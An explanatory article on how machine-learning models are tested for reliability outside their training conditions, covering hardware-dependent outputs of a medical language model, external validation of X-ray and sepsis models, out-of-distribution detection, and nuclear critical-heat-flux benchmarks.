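The same model can answer the same question differently on different hardware. Developers often evaluate a model on a single graphics processor, while a hospital's supplier may spread the work over several to make it faster. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two arrangements using identical models and inputs.

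The differences arise from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Splitting a calculation between processors changes the order of many such sums. The effect is usually too small to matter, but it can reverse the ranking of two possible answers with nearly equal scores. In a text reply, one changed word can alter everything that follows.

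HuatuoGPT2-7B, a medical language model, gave different outputs when run on one processor than on two for 24.9 percent of 14,369 English examination questions, 25.8 percent of 34,253 Chinese ones, and 45.8 percent of 16,407 other medical questions. A different output is not necessarily a mistake, since two differently worded replies may give equally good advice. The figures also come from a single fairly small model. A hospital that repeats the comparison should also run the model twice on the same machine, because some models generate text partly at random and their outputs would differ anyway.

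Wang and colleagues then searched for inputs on which the two arrangements would disagree. For images, a program adjusted the pixels, too slightly to change the picture's meaning, until one processor gave the right answer and several gave a wrong one. It succeeded for 21 to 43 percent of images with models that only classify images, and for 32 to 98 percent with models that also handle text. For language models, the program added invisible characters to the question. With one common software package, it found a disagreement on every question for three of the four models.

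Red teaming is a deliberate search for failures in which people or programs act as adversaries. Physicians did this by hand for part of HealthBench Professional. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but its success rate does not estimate how often the failure will occur in use, because a patient may never enter an input that took the program 40 attempts to construct. The 25 percent figure for ordinary questions is a better guide to what a hospital would notice, while the search results are more useful to engineers looking for the cause.

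In this case the search helped find a remedy. Most of the disagreement grew in a few of the network's layers. When Wang and colleagues ran only those layers at higher precision, the image search's average success rate fell from 56 to 21 percent, but with one combination of model and software it still succeeded 86 percent of the time. A cautious hospital would therefore repeat its acceptance tests on the machines that will run the model.

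### Deciding which changes to test

Researchers have mostly chosen input changes that interest them or are easy to make. *Tailoring Robustness Tests for Biomedical Foundation Models* summarises a 2025 proposal to begin with a written robustness specification for each use of a model. The specification would set priorities according to how performance is likely to deteriorate in that use and which measures matter most for the task. Its subjects would include the integrity of the model's medical knowledge, the structure of the patient population, the handling of uncertainty, and the behaviour of systems made of several parts.

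For a model that answers doctors' questions about chest X-rays, part of an invented specification might look like this.

| Change | Required response | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor rewords the question | Same answer | Fewer than 1% of correct answers flip |
| The X-ray shows the opposite finding | Answer changes | Sensitivity and specificity of at least 90% |
| The X-ray fails to upload | Model reports that it is missing | Fewer than 1% of replies describe an image |
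| A new make of scanner | Same accuracy | AUC falls by no more than 0.02 |
| The supplier changes the servers | Same answer | Fewer than 1% of correct answers flip |

Each line states the expected response before anyone runs the test, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The limits also determine how much testing is needed. By the same formula that applies to reactor protection, a tester needs 299 randomly chosen pairs of questions with no flips to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of correct answers flip. With 40 cases per change, the narrative tests could not support such a claim even if a model passed every case.

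A specification also gives a regulator something definite to check, whereas a developer can't work out from a general demand for "robustness" which tests to run. Setting the limits still takes judgement. A hospital where a radiologist reviews every X-ray might accept more flipped answers than a clinic that acts on the model's answer. The tester must also know the right response, which is easy when an image is missing and harder when a patient disputes a blood test, because the patient is sometimes right.

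No specification can cover a change that nobody thought of. Before the hardware comparison, a clinician listing risks for a medical language model would have had little reason to include the number of processors. Similarly, passing every test in the table would not show how a model handles X-rays of patients with a new type of implant. Stress tests also do not follow an operational profile, so their average result does not estimate a model's error rate at a particular hospital.

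## Medical models tested on other hospitals' data

A stress test usually changes one thing at a time, whereas a new hospital differs from the old one in its patients, scanners and working habits all at once. Generated images like those of Stammel and colleagues can imitate a new scanner, but not how another hospital's doctors order tests. External validation is more direct because evaluators count the finished model's errors on real records from other hospitals. This measures the error rate, while the theoretical bound under distribution shift could only limit it.

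### How an external validation works

Evaluators first freeze the model, including the steps that prepare its data and the threshold at which it raises an alert. If they adjust any of these after seeing the new results, they have partly trained the model on the test data. They then choose a site or years that the developer did not use, include every eligible patient from a set period, and define the outcome before looking at the scores. The test needs enough ill patients, not just enough records. If a model detects 32 of 40 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 65 to 90 percent, however many healthy patients the test included.

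The AUC shows whether the model still ranks patients well, and sensitivity and specificity at the original threshold show how often it would have missed ill patients or raised false alarms. To check calibration, evaluators plot the actual rate of illness against the predicted risk. A well-calibrated model gives a line with a slope of 1. Evaluators should also report these figures by age, sex and other subgroups, because a model can work well on average but badly for one group.

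### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that nobody had yet checked whether neural networks for radiology worked at hospitals that had not supplied their training data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They then trained networks to detect pneumonia, using the NIH data, the Mount Sinai data or both. The table shows each network's AUC.

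| Training data | Held-out X-rays from the same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Performance fell significantly in three of the five external comparisons. The two exceptions were the single-hospital models tested at Indiana, where only 39 of 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95 percent interval for the NIH model there was 0.64 to 0.81, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

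The model trained on both hospitals scored far higher than the others only when held-out X-rays from the two hospitals were pooled. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on those from NIH, much like the single-hospital models. The high combined score came from the difference in prevalence, as 34.2 percent of X-rays showed pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 1.2 percent at NIH. AUC measures how often a model ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, and in about 73 percent of these pairs the ill patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A program can rank all these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

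A network trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. An earlier version of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), notes that the metal tokens technicians use to mark the left or right side often differed between hospitals.

To test whether pneumonia models exploited such clues, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the model did about as well at Indiana as on held-out data from the two training hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the held-out score rose, but the score at Indiana did not improve.

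Calibration worsened the most. When the Mount Sinai model was tested on NIH X-rays, the slope of the calibration plot was 0.047, so an extra ten points of predicted risk corresponded to only about half a point of real risk. When the NIH model was tested on Mount Sinai X-rays, the slope was 10.4. Building a separate model for each hospital would not remove the problem, because a hospital may X-ray its intensive-care patients on one machine and its outpatients on another.

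### COVID-19 shortcuts that can survive a second hospital

Training rewarded early COVID-19 models even more strongly for recognising the source of an image. Their developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the collections also separated the two groups. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They combined 112,120 NIH X-rays, all without COVID-19, with 408 images from publications and other online sources, about three quarters of them positive. For comparison, they assembled a second collection from a single region of Spain.

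Networks trained on either collection had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection, but only 0.70 or 0.76 on images from the other. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) describes this as accuracy falling by half. More exactly, the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5. Simpler networks had the same problem. The drop remained when the Spanish X-rays counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling did not explain it.

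DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. In one experiment, they replaced the side marker on a COVID-19 X-ray with one from an uninfected patient's X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

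A good external result would not have ruled out shortcuts either. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both hospitals, a network can do better than chance at both by inferring patients' sex from their X-rays, without detecting the disease. An external test exposes only shortcuts that stop working at the new site, so evaluators also need experiments like the marker swap.

Several hospitals had one model of this type, COVID-Net, but the Allen School could not establish whether they used it in patient care or only for research. DeGrave thought doctors rarely or never used such models in patient care, partly because they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

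### Tissue slides from five hospitals

In 2021, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made external validation part of a public benchmark collection called WILDS. It includes a version of Camelyon17, a set of microscope slides of lymph nodes from five Dutch hospitals. The model predicts whether a small square of tissue contains tumour. Developers train it on slides from three hospitals, use slides from a fourth to choose settings, and test it on slides from the fifth.

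A standard network was right on 93.2 percent of held-out squares from the training hospitals, 84.9 percent at the fourth hospital and 70.3 percent at the fifth. Guessing would give about 50 percent. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the benchmark's designers had picked the most visually distinctive hospital, the fifth, for the test. The same network would have seemed much safer if the fourth had been the test site. Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied with the random seed used in training, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

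The data are public, so any developer can repeat the test. But researchers have compared methods on the fifth hospital's data for years and kept those that did well, so the test is less independent than it was in 2021.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

More than half of US hospitals use record software from Epic Systems, which released a sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic built it on data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's own documents and reports written with other health systems gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

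In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a validation of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases. It missed two thirds of the cases, and about seven in eight flagged stays were false alarms. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would therefore have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

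Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning a hospital should do first. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's statement, which presents the same 183 patients as people staff might otherwise have missed. The threshold affects the number of alerts but cannot explain the low AUC, which does not depend on any threshold. Raising the threshold would also have made the model miss more cases.

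A better explanation is that the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a Michigan researcher said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise.

Timing also matters. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the model in three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays.

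| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before staff ordered related tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a high score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. Before staff acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Some decline is expected because a patient's record contains fewer test results that early, but an alert is most useful at this stage.

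The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which is also where good warnings would help most.

### The revised model at new sites

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan results appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. It released version 2, which hospitals can retrain on their own records, in 2022. This version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ damage. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still ran version 1.

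*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
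| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 did better at every site than version 1, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's own figures for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the external ones this time. However, all four health systems had first tuned the model on their own records, so the study tested four local versions and cannot show how well the untuned product works.

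The same score meant different things at different hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of cases. That figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, because the model has no reliable score for them. Including them lowers Michigan's sensitivity to about 42 percent (0.60 × 0.70).

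Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that begins on the ward. At Emory, 72 percent of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39 percent at Michigan. Most alerts were false at every hospital. Staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

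### One model, several scores

When a model makes dozens of predictions during each stay, its measured performance depends on how evaluators score those predictions, even on the same patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the untuned version 2 on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, without showing staff its output. They first gave each stay a single score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86.

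That method uses knowledge of when sepsis will begin, which clinicians don't have at the bedside. It also gives higher scores because most patients without sepsis have short stays, which leave little time for a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they silenced each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, as many hospitals do, the average AUC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

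The model also performed worse than average on patients over 69, who had more than half of all the sepsis cases. Even the single-score method gave an AUC of only 0.75 for this group. Among patients without sepsis, the model flagged about a third of those over 69 at the chosen threshold, but fewer than one in a hundred of those under 34.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a version trained on local records on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. It did better, with an AUC of 0.89 per encounter and 0.84 per prediction with an eight-hour horizon. Local training may account for much of the difference from Tuttle's 0.62, but the methods also differ. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so the fact that most sepsis begins early did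 not raise the model's AUC.

As in the pneumonia study, combining different groups raised the overall AUC. Emergency patients who went home made up 68 percent of the encounters at Mass General Brigham, and very few of them had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below the rest. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. With the same scores, the AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 under a definition used for public health surveillance to 0.94 under one based on hospital quality rules.

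### The same hospital in later years

An external validation can also use later data from the same hospital. Conditions can change abruptly, as they did in the pandemic. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in alerts from Epic's first sepsis model at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because operations had been cancelled.

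Gradual changes can also affect a model's performance. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on a set that extended to January 2022. The periods overlap, so time may not fully explain the difference. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in weekly results over nearly six months, but a hospital may keep a model for years.

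### Whether accuracy carries over along a line

External validation would matter less if a model's accuracy on familiar data predicted its accuracy elsewhere. John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues argued in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that it often does. They compared many image classifiers on familiar and shifted versions of the same task. On most tasks, the results fell close to a straight line after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent:

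Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + b

P is the training distribution, Q is the new one, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 90 percent accuracy on P gets about 78 percent on Q, and one with 95 percent gets about 87 percent. All models lose accuracy, but the most accurate model on P is still the most accurate on Q. A developer could then choose between models without any data from the new hospital, and could estimate the loss in accuracy by testing a few models there.

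Miller and colleagues reported Camelyon17 as one of the exceptions to the usual link between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Networks with nearly the same accuracy at the training hospitals differed widely at the fifth hospital. Similarly, Google's eye-pressure models had performed about equally well on British volunteers but varied more on non-British volunteers. In the pneumonia experiment with unequal disease rates, the shortcut improved the score on data from the training hospitals but not on data from Indiana.

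Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that the standard datasets favour the claim that models more accurate on their original data are also more accurate on new data. They point out that a dataset can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut lowers accuracy on the new data. If the shortcut still helps there, models that use it score higher on both the original and the new data, and the results form a line. Such a dataset can't show which models would fail at a hospital where the shortcut misleads them.

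Another 2025 paper by Salaudeen and other colleagues, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argues that averaging can also create the correlation between models' accuracy on original and shifted data. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 85 to 90 percent for 70 percent of a hospital's patients, and lowers it from 60 to 55 percent for the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 77.5 to 79.5 percent, which hides the decline for the second group. In standard datasets, the paper found subsets of the shifted data on which models with higher accuracy on the original data did worse. These subsets sometimes included more than half of the shifted data.

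The line is therefore a reasonable guide when every case in the new data is somewhat harder than in the original data. It is least reliable when models depend on shortcuts, and developers usually cannot tell beforehand which situation applies.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A hospital could also use a second program, called an out-of-distribution detector, to check whether each patient's case resembles the model's training data. The simplest detectors flag cases in which the model's highest predicted probability is low. Others measure how far a case lies from the training data, using either the original measurements or the network's internal representation of them. The hospital can then send flagged cases to a doctor without showing the model's answer.

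Researchers usually score a detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. They report an AUC for telling the two apart and often a second figure, the share of unfamiliar cases the detector misses when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. If that figure is 60 percent and 200 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are unfamiliar, the detector would flag 80 of them along with 490 familiar patients, so about one flag in seven would be correct.

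Azizmalayeri found that existing detectors miss subtle shifts in tables of patient data, but detectors also have difficulty with medical images. OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark by Max Gutbrod and colleagues, tests 24 detection methods on 14 medical datasets, grouped by how far they depart from the training data. Methods that did well on everyday photographs often lost their advantage on medical images.

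One reason for these failures is that unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones a model gets wrong. An X-ray with a new style of side marker may look unusual but still be easy to read. A patient who is unusual only in taking a particular drug may look ordinary on dozens of other measurements, even though the drug changes what a blood test result means. A detector that examines only inputs also cannot detect a pure concept shift.

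A high detection score can also be clinically useless. Since a network can identify the hospital from almost any X-ray, a detector could correctly flag every film from a new site without helping a doctor decide which readings to distrust. It is more useful to test whether the model makes more errors on flagged patients than on others. Azizmalayeri proposes using detection within external validation to identify shifted cases. This could show whether a poor result comes from a minority of unfamiliar patients or from a problem that affects everyone.

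### Vision-language models and reused datasets

Models trained on X-rays together with their written reports can check for many diseases without separate training for each. Ekin Tiu and colleagues trained CheXzero, published in 2022, on X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. On Spanish X-rays, its AUC was at least 0.7 for 38 of 57 findings, including 6 at 0.9 or higher, and below 0.7 for the other 19. An average AUC would not show which findings it detects reliably.

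Data that such models have not seen is also becoming harder to find. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) uses four public X-ray collections, each with a fixed role. It trains image classifiers on NIH data and tests them externally on CheXpert, from Stanford. For models that combine images and text, it uses PadChest, from Spain, for training and OpenI, from Indiana, for external testing. The study compares several starting points for the same small network. One of these had already been trained on OpenI, so the study leaves that version out of its external results on OpenI.

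This precaution requires knowing what a model was trained on. The NIH X-rays appear in the pneumonia study, the COVID-19 study and this one, and anyone can download them. A company that trains a large model on internet data may have included them, along with their labels. A hospital's own unpublished records are a safer external test for such a model than a well-known public collection.

### One hospital out of many

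Large studies give precise results for the hospitals they include, but they are much less informative about the next one. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the 95 percent interval around each hospital's AUC is only about 0.01 wide on either side. The four AUCs average 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.046. If the four systems were a random sample from a normal distribution of hospitals, the 95 percent range for a fifth would be

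0.87 ± 3.18 × 0.046 × √(1 + 1/4),

or from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. The factor 3.18 is large because four hospitals give a poor estimate of how much hospitals vary. More patients from the same four would hardly narrow the range. More hospitals would, especially small ones, since large academic centres tend to do this kind of research.

Records of past patients also cannot show how staff will respond to a model. The 2021 Michigan figures do not show whether a nurse who had checked 37 flagged patients to no purpose would still have responded quickly to the 38th. Live alerts can inflate a model's measured accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 counts those orders as evidence of infection, so the alert can make a patient more likely to be recorded as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after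 version 2 went live, which suggests that the effect was small. A silent trial avoids this problem, but researchers can learn whether alerts save lives only where staff see them and act on them.

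## Reactor models tested outside the range of their data

Hospitals can test a model on another hospital's records, but reactor operators have no comparable set of accident records. Since 1949, however, laboratories have measured one quantity that matters to reactor safety. Developers can train a model on some of these data, then measure its error outside the training range by testing it on data from wider tubes, faster flows or differently shaped channels.

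### The limit on cooling

When water boils on a fuel rod, bubbles form, break away and carry heat off efficiently. If the rod gives off heat fast enough, steam blankets the surface or the last film of liquid dries out, and cooling abruptly worsens. The nuclear reaction keeps producing heat, so the metal tube around the fuel gets much hotter, oxidises faster and may fail. The rate of heating at which cooling worsens in this way is the critical heat flux (CHF), usually given in kilowatts per square metre of surface.

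Engineers measure the safety margin by dividing the predicted CHF by the actual heat flux at the same place. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Vertical Tubes by Physics-informed Neural Networks* (Ahmed, Gatti and Zio, 2025) gives 1.3 as the lowest ratio that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows. If the true CHF is 1,000 kW/m², an exact prediction would allow a heat flux of 1,000/1.3 = 769 kW/m². A conservative (too low) prediction of 750 would allow only 577, so the fuel would produce a quarter less heat than it safely could. A non-conservative (too high) prediction of 1,135 would allow 873, and the real ratio would be 1.15 instead of 1.3. The usual measures of accuracy ignore the direction of the error, although only predictions that are too high endanger the fuel.

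Nobody can yet calculate CHF accurately from basic physics. A standard tool is the 2006 lookup table by Groeneveld and colleagues. It lists CHF for a tube 8 mm wide at many combinations of three quantities:

- pressure
- mass flux, the kilograms of water passing through each square metre of the channel's cross-section per second
- quality, roughly the share of the water's mass that has turned to steam.

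The user interpolates between entries and then corrects for the tube's diameter D:

CHF at diameter D = CHF at 8 mm × √(8 mm / D).

The NRC later released most of the data behind the table, 24,579 measurements from 59 sources, all taken in vertical tubes heated evenly along their length. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing in Nuclear Engineering* that the table's mean absolute error on these data is about 20 percent, compared with 8 percent for an example neural network. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained on a random 80 percent of the data and tested on the rest, with errors of 22.3 percent for the table and 10.1 percent for a neural network. But a random split puts measurements from the same laboratory rigs in both parts, so it is an ordinary held-out test.

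### A blind test with 48 models

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, organised a benchmark in which participants trained models on the public data and then predicted CHF for 560 measurements from four other datasets. Only the organisers knew the measured values.

The organisers also had to withhold the water's inlet temperature. In a steady test, all the heat from the tube wall goes into the water, so

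CHF = G × D × Δh / (4L),

where G is the mass flux, D the diameter, L the heated length and Δh the energy each kilogram of water gains between inlet and outlet. Anyone who knew the conditions at both ends could calculate the answer without a model. For the first measurement in the public data, the formula gives about 433 kW/m², and the experimenters recorded 442.

The blind data included 219 measurements from tubes wider than 16 mm, the widest in the public data, and 34 with a mass flux above 8,000, slightly more than the public maximum. The largest diameter was 37.5 mm and the largest mass flux was 18,580. *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing in Nuclear Engineering: Phase I Results* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) reports on 48 models from 31 institutions. About two thirds were neural networks and most of the others were tree-based.

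| Data | Measurements | Error of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 24,579 | 3 to 5 times lower than the table's |
| Blind, inside the public range | about 310 | 2 to 3 times lower |
| Blind, tubes wider than 16 mm | 219 | 2 times lower |
| Blind, mass flux above 8,000 | 34 | No comparison possible |

The first row overstates the models' advantage because it includes the data they trained on. The second is a fairer measure of their advantage within the range. In the wide tubes, the best models are still more accurate than the table, but the ratio does not show the size of either error, and the models' errors rose significantly there. The table has no entries for the fastest flows.

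These ratios also describe the models that turned out best, but a reactor designer would have to choose a model before seeing the blind results. The organisers partly allowed for this by asking anyone who submitted several models to rank them beforehand by expected performance.

### Why tree-based models seemed to extrapolate better

Neural networks lost more accuracy than tree-based models in the wide tubes. A tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tube is wider than 12 mm, and predicts from the training measurements with the same answers. Extra width beyond the largest cutoff doesn't change the answers, so the prediction stays flat outside the training data. A neural network tends to continue the slope it had at the edge of the data, so its error can grow without limit.

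A flat prediction can still be badly wrong. If the lookup table's diameter correction held beyond 16 mm, CHF in a 37.5 mm tube would be √(16/37.5), or 65 percent, of its value in a 16 mm tube. A tree that predicted no change would then overestimate CHF by 53 percent, an error on the unsafe side. Le Corre and colleagues say only that the trees "seem" to extrapolate better, based on two directions of extrapolation.

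### Measuring how far a test goes beyond the data

A test case can lie within the training range of every input and still differ from all the training data. Suppose the training data contain high pressures only with slow flow and low pressures only with fast flow. A test at high pressure and fast flow is within both ranges, but the combination is new.

The convex hull detects such cases. It is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around them. The NEA organisers used a five-dimensional hull, with one dimension for each input. For every blind measurement, they calculated the volume V that including the point would add to the hull. If V is zero, the model is interpolating. Otherwise, the fifth root of V is a length that indicates how far the model is extrapolating.

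By this measure, random held-out tests involve hardly any extrapolation. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) found only 66 of 2,458 held-out tube measurements outside the hull of the training data. It also tested models on a British series from the 1960s that was absent from the public database, and every point lay inside the hull. Withholding a test set prevents developers from tuning a model to the answers, but the test cases can still fall within the range of the training data.

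A hull can also contain large empty regions where a model has no data to learn from. The organisers test predictions in these regions with "slices", each of which holds four inputs constant and varies the fifth in equal steps. There are two slices for each input, and the organisers check whether the predictions follow a physically plausible curve. The table shows the CHF, in kW/m², that the example neural network, which has a mean error of 8 percent, predicts as the tube gets wider.

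| Diameter | Lookup table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 1,258 | 658 |
| 5 mm | 796 | 305 |
| 8 mm | 629 | 450 |
| 11 mm | 537 | 377 |
| 15 mm | 459 | 484 |
| 16 mm | 445 | 439 |

The network's prediction falls, rises, falls and rises again, which is hard to explain physically. The table's prediction declines smoothly, but this doesn't prove the table is right, because its diameter formula always produces a smooth decline. At 5 mm the two predictions differ by a factor of 2.6, so at least one is far off, and the average error does not show this.

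Le Corre and colleagues saw no obvious overfitting in the submitted models in most cases. The models' predictions agreed fairly well as mass flux and quality varied, provided there were data nearby. They differed more as diameter varied, and they differed widely wherever data were missing, even inside the overall range. A reactor designer could use this disagreement as a warning without knowing the right answer, although models trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

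### The second phase of the benchmark

The NEA plans to publish the full report on the first phase at the end of 2026, according to OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing in Nuclear Engineering*. In the second phase, which began in May 2026, participants try to transfer what a model has learned from simple tubes to other shapes. The first part of this phase covers uneven heating and the ring-shaped gap between two tubes, for which the NEA has 2,215 measurements. Participants must submit predictions by September 2027. They will work on bundles of fuel rods later.

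A real fuel rod produces heat unevenly along its length. In *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power*, Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025) collected 651 measurements with even heating and 888 with uneven heating from a Korean report. A neural network trained on even heating predicted held-out cases with even heating well, but was much less accurate on uneven heating. The lookup table also became less accurate, even with a correction for the heating pattern. Its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, rose from about 20 to 36 percent.

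### From single tubes to a bundle of rods

In most power reactors, cooling water flows up between the fuel rods, mixing sideways between channels and passing the spacer grids that hold the rods apart. A single tube has no sideways mixing or spacer grids, but public data on rod bundles are too limited to train a good model. Furlong, Salko and colleagues therefore tested whether models trained only on tube data would work in a bundle of 25 heated rods (*Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, 2026). They installed the models in CTF, a program that calculates the flow, pressure and steam in each channel.

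One model was purely learned. Two others were hybrids, which start from an older method and add a learned correction:

predicted CHF = older method's estimate + learned correction.

The older method may supply useful structure where data are missing. *On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019) warned that purely learned models would do poorly on heated plates if their training data included no plates.

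The February 2026 study covered eight experiments. The table gives errors in percent, with a plus sign where the method predicted a higher limit than the experimenters measured.

| Experiment | Lookup table | Purely learned | Hybrid based on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.1 | −23.2 | −12.2 | +6.2 |
| 74.2 | −22.9 | −18.1 | +4.2 |
| 74.3 | −13.5 | −12.4 | −14.8 |
| 74.4 | −24.1 | −13.6 | +13.5 |
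| 75.1 | −23.7 | −16.5 | +2.9 |
| 75.2 | −21.4 | −13.8 | +3.2 |
| 75.3 | −13.5 | −16.3 | −5.7 |
| 75.4 | −28.1 | −15.5 | +0.9 |
| Mean with signs | −21.3 | −14.8 | +1.3 |
| Mean without signs | 21.3 | 14.8 | 6.4 |

Furlong and colleagues report a mean error of 1.30 percent for the hybrid, but this is a signed average, in which the two large underpredictions cancel most of the overpredictions. If signs are ignored, the hybrid's average error was 6.4 percent. For each of the other two methods, all the errors have the same sign, so ignoring signs doesn't change the size of the average. Comparing 1.3 with 14.8 percent therefore makes the hybrid look eleven times as accurate as the purely learned model, when it was a little more than twice as accurate.

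The hybrid also predicted too high a limit in six of the eight experiments, which Furlong and colleagues acknowledge is undesirable. The purely learned model was less accurate, but it never made the unsafe error of predicting too high a limit. If its underprediction of about 15 percent stayed steady in other bundles, a designer could correct it more easily than the hybrid's errors, which range from −15 to +14 percent.

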